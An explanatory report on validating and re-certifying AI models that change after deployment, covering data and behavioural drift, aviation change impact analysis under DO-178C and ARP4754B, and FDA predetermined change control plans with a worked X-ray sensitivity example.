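# Validating and re-certifying AI models that change after deployment

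## What a safety sign-off covers and how a released model can change

A safety sign-off is a formal decision that a product is safe enough to sell or use. For an AI model, the decision rests on tests of one version, and that version rarely stays unchanged for long. Makers retrain their models on newer data, customers change the settings, and suppliers replace models that other companies have built products on. Re-certification means deciding whether the old sign-off still applies after such a change, and gathering new evidence where it doesn't. Medical regulators and engineers of safety-critical software, such as aircraft software, are familiar with this problem. It now extends to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and to frontier models, the most capable of them.

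### Verification, validation, certification and monitoring

Verification checks that developers built a product to its specification. If the specification calls for a risk between 0 and 100%, computed from the latest blood test, verification confirms that the software uses the latest blood test and never returns 130%. A product can pass verification and still be useless if the specification was wrong for the job, which is what validation checks. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for a "specific intended use or application", a definition it takes from an international quality standard.

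Certification is an authorized body's declaration, based on that evidence, that the product meets the rules. The body is usually a regulator or an accredited assessor. In post-market monitoring, which starts after release, the maker and the users collect data on how the product performs in real work and look for harm that the tests missed.

Verification compares one build of the software with one specification. Validation tests one set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output) on one sample of cases from certain places and years. A certificate can cover only what this evidence supports. Monitoring also needs a baseline (the earlier version and its test results), because an error rate of 6% means little without a comparison.

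A model's test results may not hold for other patients or settings. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found 0.65 deaths overall for every death it predicted. For a new group of patients, the plausible range for that ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times the true number of deaths or only about half. The paper also describes a neural network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 is chance, but the score fell to 0.52 when researchers compared only patients who were alike in factors such as age, symptoms and type of scanner. Much of the original result had apparently come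 from clues such as which machine took the picture. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns against reading the word "validated" as approval for clinical use, as people sometimes do.

### The ways a released system changes

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for adapting a trained model, but leaves out output filters and human review. A coarser classification is more useful for deciding what to re-test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European policy institute CERRE, sorts changes by layer: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organization that runs it.

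Changes to the model alter what it has learned. In scheduled retraining, the maker trains the model again at set intervals on newer or additional data. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialized data set, such as one hospital's records. A model that learns in use adjusts its weights based on the cases it processes, so these changes have no release date.

A system can change without any change to the model's weights. An operator may rewrite the system prompt (the instructions a language model receives before each user's request) or connect the model to a new tool, such as a search engine or a customer database. These changes can matter more than retraining. For example, a chatbot that is allowed to send payments poses risks that were not covered by tests of the chatbot without that permission.

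Safeguards include the filters that block certain requests or answers and the thresholds at which software acts. CERRE gives the example of a personnel department that lowers the cut-off in a tool for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the system's risks even though no code or training data has changed. Organizational changes can happen entirely outside the software. For example, a hospital may stop asking a second doctor to confirm the model's warnings, even though the original approval was based on having that second doctor.

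When a supplier replaces a model, the change is at the model layer, but the company whose product depends on that model doesn't make the change and may not hear of it. The product usually calls the model by name through an API, a connection between two programs, and the supplier can change the model without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced ten documented releases over nineteen months under one name that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its chat model. Some suppliers offer version pinning, which lets a customer keep its product on one exact version.

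### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model keeps its weights until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive model is designed to change after release by learning from new data. According to a 2019 discussion paper from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, AI devices on the market had typically been locked, and changes beyond the original authorization would probably need review before sale.

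A model can adapt in distinct versions or continuously, and the difference matters a great deal to a reviewer. *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA (2026), reserves "adaptive" for models that change in distinct steps, each of which gives a clear point for evaluation. A model that updates with every case has no such point, so the version tested is already slightly out of date when testing ends.

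The FDA researchers use a stricter definition of "locked", under which the same input always gives the same result. That definition suits a risk formula better than a language model, which usually chooses its words with some randomness. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, whose work *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes, found that answers from a single version differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they repeated their questions. Any test of whether a language model has changed must allow for this variation.

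### Data drift and behavioral drift

A locked model can become inaccurate even if it is never updated. EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The formula still distinguished riskier operations from safer ones about as well as before, but by the end its average predicted risk was almost three times the actual death rate.

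This is data drift, a change in a model's inputs or the conditions in which it is used. Specialists divide it into covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, and concept drift, in which the same inputs come to imply a different outcome. Both seem to have affected EuroSCORE. The average patient grew older, and a patient with a given profile became less likely to die as care improved. Using a model can also cause drift. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, fewer of those patients die than the model predicted.

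Behavioral drift is a change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same inputs. In another study summarized in *A Calibrated Instrument*, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name. By the second test, the mix of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had flipped. Drift can have causes other than a change in the weights. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that in August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests, along with corrupted output, while the API stayed the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) accordingly counts the test date as part of the system under test, alongside the model version and request settings.

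To a user, both kinds of drift look like worse results. Rerunning a stored set of inputs helps to tell them apart. If the answers have changed by more than the system's ordinary randomness, the system has changed. If the answers are the same but results in the field have worsened, the cause probably lies in the patients, customers or data.

### A hospital risk score, change by change

Yearly updating is ordinary practice in medicine. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* describes how the makers of QRISK2, a British score for ten-year cardiovascular disease risk, recalibrated it every year to the latest patient database.

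A hypothetical score of the same sort estimates a surgical patient's risk of dying within 30 days. A formula combines age, diagnoses and laboratory results with a few findings that a supplier's language model extracts from the doctors' notes. The software alerts a nurse when the score is above 10%. The maker retrains the formula every year. The original approval was based on software tests, a security test, and a trial on past patients. The trial measured ranking (whether patients who died had higher scores), calibration (whether, for example, about 10% of patients with a score of 10% died), results for each patient group, and the number of alerts.

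| Change | Original evidence that still holds | Evidence to gather again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly retraining of the formula | Software and security tests | Ranking, calibration, group results, alert numbers |
| Fine-tuning of the note reader | Tests of the formula on correct findings | Accuracy of the findings, then of the whole score |
| Formula learns from every discharge | Tests of data feeds and display | Accuracy, repeatedly, and limits on how far the formula may move |
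| New system prompt for the note reader | Tests of the formula on correct findings | Accuracy of the findings, then of the whole score |
| Note reader gains access to pharmacy records | Tests of the formula on correct findings | Accuracy, security, behavior when the records are unavailable |
| Alert threshold falls from 10% to 7% | Ranking and calibration | Missed cases, false alarms, nurses' workload |
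| Supplier replaces the note reader | Tests of the formula on correct findings | Accuracy, output format, refusals, then the whole score |
| No update, but patients and care change | Software tests | Calibration above all, then ranking and group results |

CERRE notes that, under the European Commission's guide to its product rules, a maker need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification leaves unaffected, even if the modification is major. The hard part is knowing which aspects are unaffected.

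Group results are an example, because retraining that improves the overall score may still harm women or Black patients in particular. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied this with data from 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They used data from 2013 to build models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then followed the models for ten years with and without updates. Updates meant to improve accuracy for the whole population sometimes widened the gaps between groups, sometimes narrowed them and sometimes made no difference. Group results therefore have to go in the right-hand column.

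Changing a model can also affect other products that use its output. CERRE describes a surgical risk score whose maker recalibrates it and improves it for elderly patients. A separate ward alarm sets its sensitivity by that score, so the alarm may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

A model's score can fall even when retraining has improved it, because the maker will normally test the new version on new patients, who may be harder to predict. Suppose last year's version scored 0.85 for ranking on last year's patients but scores only 0.80 on this year's, while this year's version scores 0.84 on this year's patients. Burgon and colleagues separate the two effects. "Learning" is the new version's score minus the old version's score, both on the new patients: 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04. "Potential" is the old version's score on the old patients minus its score on the new ones: 0.85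 − 0.80 = 0.05. The visible change is learning minus potential, or −0.01. In this example, retraining recovered most of the loss caused by harder patients. The maker can use the same arithmetic to detect an apparent improvement that came entirely from easier patients, but has to keep the old version and run it again.

### Delay or stale approval

A full review of every update delays improvements and repairs. With no review, the sign-off describes a product that no longer exists.

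Delaying updates can make a model less accurate. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed five years of records from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, through a model that forecasts how many emergency patients will need a bed. The hospital admitted about 38 a day. The forecast was off by an average of 2.7 beds a day with monthly retraining, 4.1 with yearly retraining and 7.7 with none. In 2024, the model that was never retrained was off by 10.6. A review that permitted one update a year would therefore have kept most of the benefit in this case, while a review that blocked updates would have left the hospital with a much less accurate forecast. Repairs are more urgent than routine retraining. If every fix for Claude's faults in 2025 had needed months of review, customers would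 have had to put up with corrupted output or stop using the model.

But delaying an update does no harm if the update is no improvement. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that a more recent model was not automatically better. When there were few current outcomes to learn from, simply correcting the score's overall level was more reliable than refitting the whole score.

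Stale approval is harder to measure, partly because outsiders often can't tell whether an approval has gone stale. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering requests was the one that produced those results. The finding rests on public documents. It shows that customers and regulators have to take the company's word that the models are the same, but not that the models differ.

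Five views have emerged on how approval should cope:

- Developers should trace what each update touches and repeat every check that it could affect.
- Regulators should approve planned changes in advance, so that a maker needs no new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain of the American rules.
- A new review should follow only a change that matters enough, such as a "substantial modification" in EU law or a rise in a frontier model's dangerous capabilities.
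- Regulators should certify the developer's methods of building, testing and releasing models, and let a certified developer issue new versions without separate approval.
- Regulators should accept less proof before release in exchange for continuous checks in use, a trade that the FDA is considering for generative AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

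## Re-verify what each change affects: change impact analysis in safety-critical software

Aircraft engineers have followed the first of these views for decades. They don't assume that any change is harmless, however small, but they re-verify only what the change affects. They use a change impact analysis to separate the affected parts from the rest.

Engineers can limit re-verification to what a change affects because software doesn't wear out. A routine that nobody has edited will behave as it did in earlier tests, provided it gets the same kinds of input, runs on the same processor and has enough time and memory. Repeating those tests costs money, provides no new information and takes engineers away from the places where an error is likely. Checking only the edited lines is worse, because a correct edit in one routine can cause a failure in another that uses its results.

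The maker has to prove that a change leaves existing software unaffected. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), written for staff of the US aviation regulator, let software keep its old approval only after analyses of control flow, data flow, memory and timing had shown that the change did not affect it. The order also ruled out counting lines of code to decide whether a change was minor. Changing one constant in a stall warning can matter more than adding a thousand lines to a maintenance log.

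The proviso about inputs can fail even when the software doesn't change. The FAA gave the example of an air data computer, which calculates speed and altitude from pressure sensors. A maker certifies it on piston aircraft that fly below 14,500 feet, then installs it in a corporate jet that flies at 50,000 feet. The code is identical, but the maker has to show again that it is fit for use. The heart-surgery formula in the previous section had the same problem when the patients it was used on changed.

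### From change request to approval

Impact analysis depends on records that exist before anyone proposes a change. DO-178C is the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software. It requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, so engineers can follow the links in either direction. It also grades software by the worst result of a failure, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety), and requires more evidence at the more severe levels. At Levels A to C, developers must measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code's structure the tests exercised.

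Current American guidance on changes is short. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA tells makers who change software approved under earlier editions of the standard to conduct a change impact analysis, carry out the verification it indicates and summarize the results in the certification documents. The 2003 order described the work in much more detail. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced that order and dropped its chapters on changes to avoid duplicating or conflicting with newer guidance, but those chapters still explain the steps clearly.

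The process begins with a written description of the change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *21.A.90A Scope*, which sets out rules on changes to approved designs, requires the applicant to identify the configuration the change starts from and every area it changes or affects, including the manuals. The applicant also lists the requirements for which it must show compliance again. Under American guidance, before modifying older software, the maker also reviews the software's service record and plans how to resolve any safety-related problems.

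Engineers then trace the change from the altered requirements to the design, code and tests. Traceability links show only the connections designers intended, so the FAA listed nine other analyses to use alongside them.

| Analysis | What engineers look for |
| --- | --- |
| Traceability | Requirements, design, code and tests that the change touches |
| Memory margin | Too little spare memory |
| Timing margin | Tasks that miss deadlines or compete for the processor |
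| Data flow | Components that now receive different data |
| Control flow | Changes in which component triggers which |
| Input and output | Overloaded data connections or altered hardware interfaces |
| Development environment | New tools or settings that alter the finished program |
| Operational characteristics | Altered filters, limits or fault handling |
| Maintenance requirements | New or altered maintenance tasks that certification depends on |
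| Partitioning | Weaker barriers between programs that share a computer |

The order gave some rough warning signs, such as having less than 5% of memory or 10% of processing time to spare, or needing to redo more than half of the coverage analysis. The development environment is on the list because changing the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code, can change the resulting program even when the source code stays the same. A new compiler may therefore affect every part of the software at once, which makes changing it the closest equivalent in conventional software to retraining a model.

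The results determine the class of the change. Under EASA rules, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on the aircraft's airworthiness or on other listed characteristics such as weight and reliability, and every other change is major. EASA's guidance treats a change to Level A or Level B software, whose failure would have serious effects, as major unless the maker only varies a parameter within a range it has already verified. A change is also major if it moves software up or down among Levels A, B and C, or if it deeply alters Level C code.

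The maker still has to test a change, whatever its class. The FAA's *Draft AC 21 93 as modified by ASA* (2009) explains that the class determines when and how much the agency gets involved. Examples of minor changes in the 2003 order include a new format for maintenance information and a setting within a range that the maker had already tested. Even these changes lost their lighter treatment if the system had had problems in service or if operators now used it differently.

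Engineers then run regression tests, which repeat tests that the software passed before. They may test a single module on a bench, the assembled system in a simulator or the whole aircraft in flight. For older software brought up to the newer standard, the FAA might not require the maker to measure coverage again inside parts that were affected but unchanged. It did require the maker to test those parts' connections to other parts and the functions that the change could disturb.

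The maker then updates the record of which software versions make up the product and writes a summary of the analysis and its results. For a minor change, the 2003 order required the regulator to agree to the classification before the equipment went on a flying aircraft. After that, the maker could proceed without further oversight. For a major change, the regulator or its authorized representative reviewed the plan before the work and the evidence afterward. A change can also be so extensive that the aircraft needs a new type certificate, the approval for a whole design. The FAA's *Order 8110.48A* (2017) covers how to decide whether a new certificate is needed.

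### ARP4754B's four categories

DO-178C covers software, while ARP4754B covers the aircraft and systems that contain it. The standards body SAE International published ARP4754B in December 2023. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, makers must now carry out a documented impact analysis that classifies each element as unmodified and unaffected, affected, modified, or new. The category determines how much assurance work the element needs.

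The "affected" category matters most for safety. If engineers sorted parts only into changed and unchanged, they would count a warning routine that now receives different data as unchanged and not test it. "Unmodified and unaffected" is also a stronger label than "unchanged", because the maker has to justify both claims.

EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) recognizes ED-79B, the European equivalent of ARP4754B. For complex products originally certified without such a standard, it calls for an impact analysis of each change and for assurance that the change causes no regression in the existing product. It also finds that the 1996 edition of the standard did not adequately address the need for impact analysis. Jama Software reports that the FAA formally recognizes only the edition before ARP4754B, although FAA lists from 2026 state that the existing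 guidance covers the required aspects of the new edition.

### A changed module in a flight display

Suppose pilots complain that the airspeed on a cockpit display flickers in gusts. The engineers write a new filter to smooth the sensor readings, but the extra smoothing also increases the delay in the displayed airspeed from 0.1 seconds to 0.4.

The low-speed warning uses the same filtered airspeed. It must sound no more than 1 knot late when the aircraft is losing 3 knots every second. With the old filter's 0.1-second delay, it was 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 knots late. With the new filter's 0.4-second delay, it would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 knots late, so the warning would fail its requirement even though nobody has edited it. The engineers reduce the delay to 0.3 seconds, which makes the warning 0.9 knots late, within the limit. They also add a routine that looks for a faulty sensor, because heavier smoothing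 can hide one.

The change is major because the display is Level A software and a new filter is more than a new value within a verified range.

| Part of the display | Category | Work to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airspeed filter | Modified | Review requirements and code, run module tests with coverage measurement, test it with the rest of the display |
| Check for a faulty sensor | New | All the work for new software, starting with its requirements |
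| Low-speed warning | Affected | Rerun tests of its requirements and its connection to the filter |
| Airspeed scale on the screen | Affected | Rerun display tests, then try it in simulated gusts with pilots |
| Altitude and attitude, on the same processor | Unmodified and unaffected, if the timing and memory analyses confirm it | No repeat of functional tests |
| Navigation map, in a separate partition | Unmodified and unaffected, if the partitioning analysis confirms it | No repeat of functional tests |
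| Screen hardware | Unmodified and unaffected | No repeat of vibration or temperature tests |

Most of the savings come from not repeating the altitude, attitude, map and hardware tests. The analysis is useful for the low-speed warning because the 0.4-second filter could have passed all its own tests without revealing its effect on that warning. The analysis still relies on assumptions about how pilots will react, and such assumptions proved badly wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX.

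Other industries take the same approach. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, calls for an impact analysis before software is modified and recommends wider re-checking where the required level of safety is higher. Under ISO 26262, for road vehicles, engineers assess how a requested change would affect safety before anyone approves it, though separate UN rules on vehicle updates cover the carmaker's whole process. Under IEC 62304, for medical device software, the maker repeats any verification that the change has invalidated.

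### Contracts that limit how far a change spreads

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the argument for an aircraft is one long document, an engineer who changes the airspeed filter may have to reread all of it to find the claims that depended on the old filter. A modular safety case gives each part of the system its own argument and joins the arguments with contracts, which record what one module guarantees and what another assumes.

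In the display, the argument for the filter could guarantee that airspeed reaches other modules within 0.33 seconds, and the argument for the low-speed warning could rely on that figure. A 0.4-second filter would break this contract, so the engineers would have to reopen the argument for the warning. They could leave that argument unchanged if they installed a 0.3-second filter, though they would still test that the filter met its guarantee.

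If the contract allows only the current filter's delay, almost any new filter will break it, but if it allows much more, every module that relies on it has to handle a delay that may never occur. A contract also covers only the dependencies that somebody thought to write down. Modules that exchange no data can still interfere with each other through shared memory or processing time, which is why partitioning matters so much in aircraft.

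The 2003 FAA order described a barrier of this sort in a navigation system. For the aircraft, losing navigation altogether would be a minor failure, but a misleading position would be more serious. The system ran on an off-the-shelf operating system, which could qualify with the modest evidence required for Level D if the maker showed that its failures could only switch navigation off, never corrupt the position. An update to the operating system would then raise the fairly narrow question of whether its failures could now do anything worse than switch navigation off.

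### Where the records fall short

Impact analysis depends on accurate records of which tests cover which requirements. Jama Software describes manufacturers that keep these links in spreadsheets, which can look complete even when some links are out of date. When somebody changes a requirement, the spreadsheet doesn't flag the tests that depend on it. Jama sells software that does, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the weakness is real. An engineer who relies on an outdated link can classify an affected part as unaffected, and the records will appear to support the mistake.

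Older products are harder still. EASA warns that their design data may have been produced less rigorously than under current standards, and it wants the change process to account for that.

Security doesn't fit the pattern well either. In an industry working group's report, *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report*, Schwindt, Sullivan and Stern found that the guidance on security changes, unlike the guidance on software and hardware, set the amount of paperwork by how serious an attack on the existing product would be, whatever the change was. The maker of an older aircraft that never had a security assessment might not know how serious an attack would be, and might have to study systems well beyond the one it was changing, even for a small change.

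### Why a neural network resists the method

Ordinary retraining can change all of a neural network's weights, leaving no part of it unmodified. An engineer can freeze some of the weights and train only the rest, but the frozen and retrained weights still contribute to the same outputs, so the old test results don't carry over.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) identifies two parts of DO-178C that do not work for neural networks. The first is tracing, because nobody can in practice identify the weights that recognize a stop sign the way a programmer can identify the lines of code that carry out a requirement. The second is structural coverage. A network's code is a simple series of arithmetic operations that runs in much the same way for every input, so a single random image can exercise all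 of it. Coverage of 100% therefore shows almost nothing about how the network behaves.

Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the idea of handling weights as a file of parameter data, even though the European rules are lenient about parameters that stay within a verified range. The maker would have to verify all the behavior that results from the file, which is practical for a short configuration table but impossible for a large network.

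Impact analysis still works outside the network. Engineers can treat the whole network as one modified element, classify everything that uses its output as affected, and keep the existing evidence for the rest. The table for the hospital risk score in the previous section takes this approach. But engineers cannot use impact analysis to justify skipping any test of the network itself. Repeating every test is manageable for a network that recognizes a dozen kinds of airport sign, but much harder for a general-purpose model, which has no complete list of functions to retest and in which fine-tuning for one task can disturb others.

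### Two networks and a monitor

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way for neural networks to meet the existing standard, DO-178C, in the least critical software. The standard distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to turn directly into code. The researchers treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. The objectives for low-level requirements don't apply at Level D, so developers don't have to trace the weights. They write ordinary requirements for what the network should achieve and test it against those. The approach is legitimate, but it works because Level D requires so little, and it provides no way to see what retraining has changed in the network.

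A later study used a different design to reach Level C. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames center, built a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. Level D would be enough if the system only informed the pilots, but the researchers wanted a version that could warn the crew or brake automatically, for instance when an aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission.

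The system uses two networks of different designs, built by different people in different programming languages and trained on images from two different flight simulators. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the results and blocks the output unless both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place. The argument is that two networks this different will seldom make the same mistake, so each can meet the Level D objectives while the system as a whole meets those of Level C.

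This design also limits how far the effects of an update spread. If engineers retrained one network, the other's own test results would still be valid. The monitor would be affected, even though its code would not change. It measures agreement by dividing the area that the two networks' boxes share by the total area they cover, and it requires a result of at least 0.32. The researchers chose that threshold from test results for this pair of networks, so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. A retrained network would draw different boxes, so the engineers would have to check the threshold again. They would also need new evidence that the two networks still tended to make different mistakes.

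The study's images came from simulators, and the researchers chose the threshold based on availability, so it doesn't establish how far apart two boxes can be before the result is unsafe. The study shows how a maker might meet the standard's objectives, but the researchers didn't put a retrained version through the process.

Dmitriev and colleagues' handling of data may be more useful for updates than their pair of networks. They treat the data sets as requirements, because the data determine what the network does. They specified images from three airports, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at four times of day and within set ranges of distance and height. They tagged each image with the requirements it met and kept every version of the data sets. If a later version added images of snow, an engineer could see which ones were new and whether the tests included enough of them. The records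 wouldn't show whether the extra snow images had made the network worse in fog, so the engineer would still have to test it in fog.

### Learning assurance and learning in operation

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends the traditional process to cover the data and the training. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss flight software company Daedalean, describes the steps. Developers first set requirements and prepare data to match them. They choose the measures of success and the candidate designs, train the models, select one and evaluate it on test data not used in training. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as required, because the conversion can alter its results. An independent check confirms that they used the data correctly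 throughout, and the last step is to verify the complete system against its requirements.

An engineer can use this process to trace an update through the stages of development, even though nobody can trace it through the weights. If the maker only moves the model to a new processor, the data and training are unaffected, and work restarts at the conversion stage. If the maker retrains on new images, work restarts at data preparation, and every later stage follows. Retraining therefore means repeating nearly all of the learning process, but not the work on the requirements, if they still hold, or on the conventional parts of the system.

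Aviation rules for AI were incomplete when *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviewed them in November 2024. The paper reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components. The second version of EASA's concept paper, then under review, covered AI that assists people or works with them, and set objectives without detailed instructions for meeting them. The FAA preferred to gain experience with individual applicants before writing guidance. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee was drafting a dedicated standard, ARP6983/ED-324, and had chosen to begin with supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) in less critical systems.

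Even proposals for low-criticality systems leave the handling of updates vague. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) suggest monitoring a certified model in use and considering recertification after a "significant" update, but they don't define "significant". They also combine the results of many checks into a weighted score from 0 to 100. This departs from the logic of impact analysis, because good documentation could make up for poor performance in bad weather. They tested the approach on a system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. Monitoring showed that the system was encountering vehicles and conditions absent from its training data. That is a good reason to retrain, but the experimental system had no structured process for updates after certification.

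Learning in operation is further off. Sridhar and colleagues exclude models that keep learning in flight, as do Dmitriev and colleagues, who expect such models to add substantial complexity. The learning assurance process in the report by EASA and Daedalean does not obviously accommodate them either, because it verifies one trained model before it is installed on the aircraft. An airline could still collect data on every flight and send it to the maker for the next version. But if the model changed its own weights in flight, the maker would have to repeat the evaluation after each change, before the crew relied on the changed model.

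## Approve planned changes in advance: predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a company usually has to apply to the FDA again before selling a medical device it has changed in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model often counts as such a change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the company ask for permission in advance. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the results that would stop a release. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorizes both, the company can make those changes later without a new application.

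A reviewer of an updated model checks that the test data were suitable, the method was sound and the results were good enough. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company and the FDA agree on the data, the method and the pass mark before anyone retrains the model. Only the result is left to check, and the company can do that itself by comparing it with the pass mark. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) still asks the company to produce the information it would have put in an application and keep it in its own records.

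This approach avoids the problem that neural networks pose for change impact analysis, because the company retests the whole model instead of tracing what retraining did to the weights. It also suits frequent updates. The children's hospital in Perth got its best forecasts from monthly retraining. One plan could cover all the updates to a model like that, whereas the company would have to file twelve applications a year if a regulator required one for each update.

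The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that tries to align their rules, lists further benefits in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90, August 2026). Reviewers would have more time for other work, and companies might attempt improvements that once cost too much to submit, such as adapting software to an underserved group of patients. These benefits are plausible, but N90 contains no measurements of them.

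### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed the idea in April 2019. A company would submit "pre-specifications" listing the changes it planned and an "algorithm change protocol" explaining how it would keep them safe. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, developers would also have to report on how their systems performed in real use, and changing a system's intended use would restart the approval process.

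Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. Before that, the FDA generally required a follow-on application to change a device already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under the act, a change that follows an authorized plan doesn't need one. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024, then reissued it on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The statute isn't limited to AI, and a separate FDA notice, *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), covers medical devices in general.

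The guidance is only advice, and a company may satisfy the law in another way. But if a company departs from its authorized plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device should reach.
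- The modification protocol, which IMDRF calls the change plan, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA suggests a table that links each planned change to the methods that apply to it, much as aircraft engineers link requirements to tests.

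The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the company can test. These can include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more makes of scanner, adding an input such as the patient's age, and tuning the model for a group within the approved patient population. Every change must stay within the device's original intended use. Changes should generally also stay within the "indications for use", which specify the condition and the patients. The FDA may allow a small exception, such as naming another compatible device.

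| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis for doctors | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet minimum specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
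| Recommended ventilator settings | Tuning for patients with a particular condition, hospital by hospital | The same tuning, tested against a different standard of the right answer |
| Check for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator update is a local change, which means the device may come to differ between hospitals or patients, while a global change is the same on every device. The company has to explain which local conditions justify a local change, and the label has to describe the version each site has. Local tuning may suit a hospital's patients better, but it leaves the company with many versions to monitor, and an average error rate across all sites could hide a version that performs badly. IMDRF warns that some countries may not allow local changes.

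The plan must also state whether updates are automatic or manual, meaning that a person takes part, for example by reviewing the retrained model before release. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, even for a device that adapts continuously, but it suggests firm boundaries on what they can change and recommends that companies discuss such updates with the agency first. If a model changes with every case, the company would have to show beforehand that any version within the boundaries is acceptable, or have the software run the test before each change takes effect.

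### A retrained X-ray model takes its test

Suppose a program examines chest X-rays and moves those with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue. The company's plan lets it retrain the model twice a year on new X-rays from the same types of machine. To test each new version, the company sequesters 500 X-rays of confirmed collapsed lungs, meaning developers cannot use them to build the model.

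The model's sensitivity is the share of collapsed lungs that it flags. The result on 500 X-rays is only an estimate, since another 500 would give a slightly different figure. The plan therefore sets its acceptance criterion for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which must be at least 90%. If p is the share detected and n is the number of X-rays, a common approximation for that lower bound is:

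p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

One retrained version detects 465 of the 500, or 93%. Its lower bound is 0.93 − 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 500), which is about 90.8%, so it passes. Another version detects 460, or 92%. Its lower bound is about 89.6%, so it fails, even though its measured sensitivity is above 90%. A version must detect at least 462 to pass.

The plan has to specify the formula as well as the pass mark. Some statisticians would use 1.645 instead of 1.96, because only the lower bound matters here. With that formula, the version that detected 460 would just pass, at 90.004%. If the company could choose between the formulas after seeing the result, it could pick the one that gave a pass.

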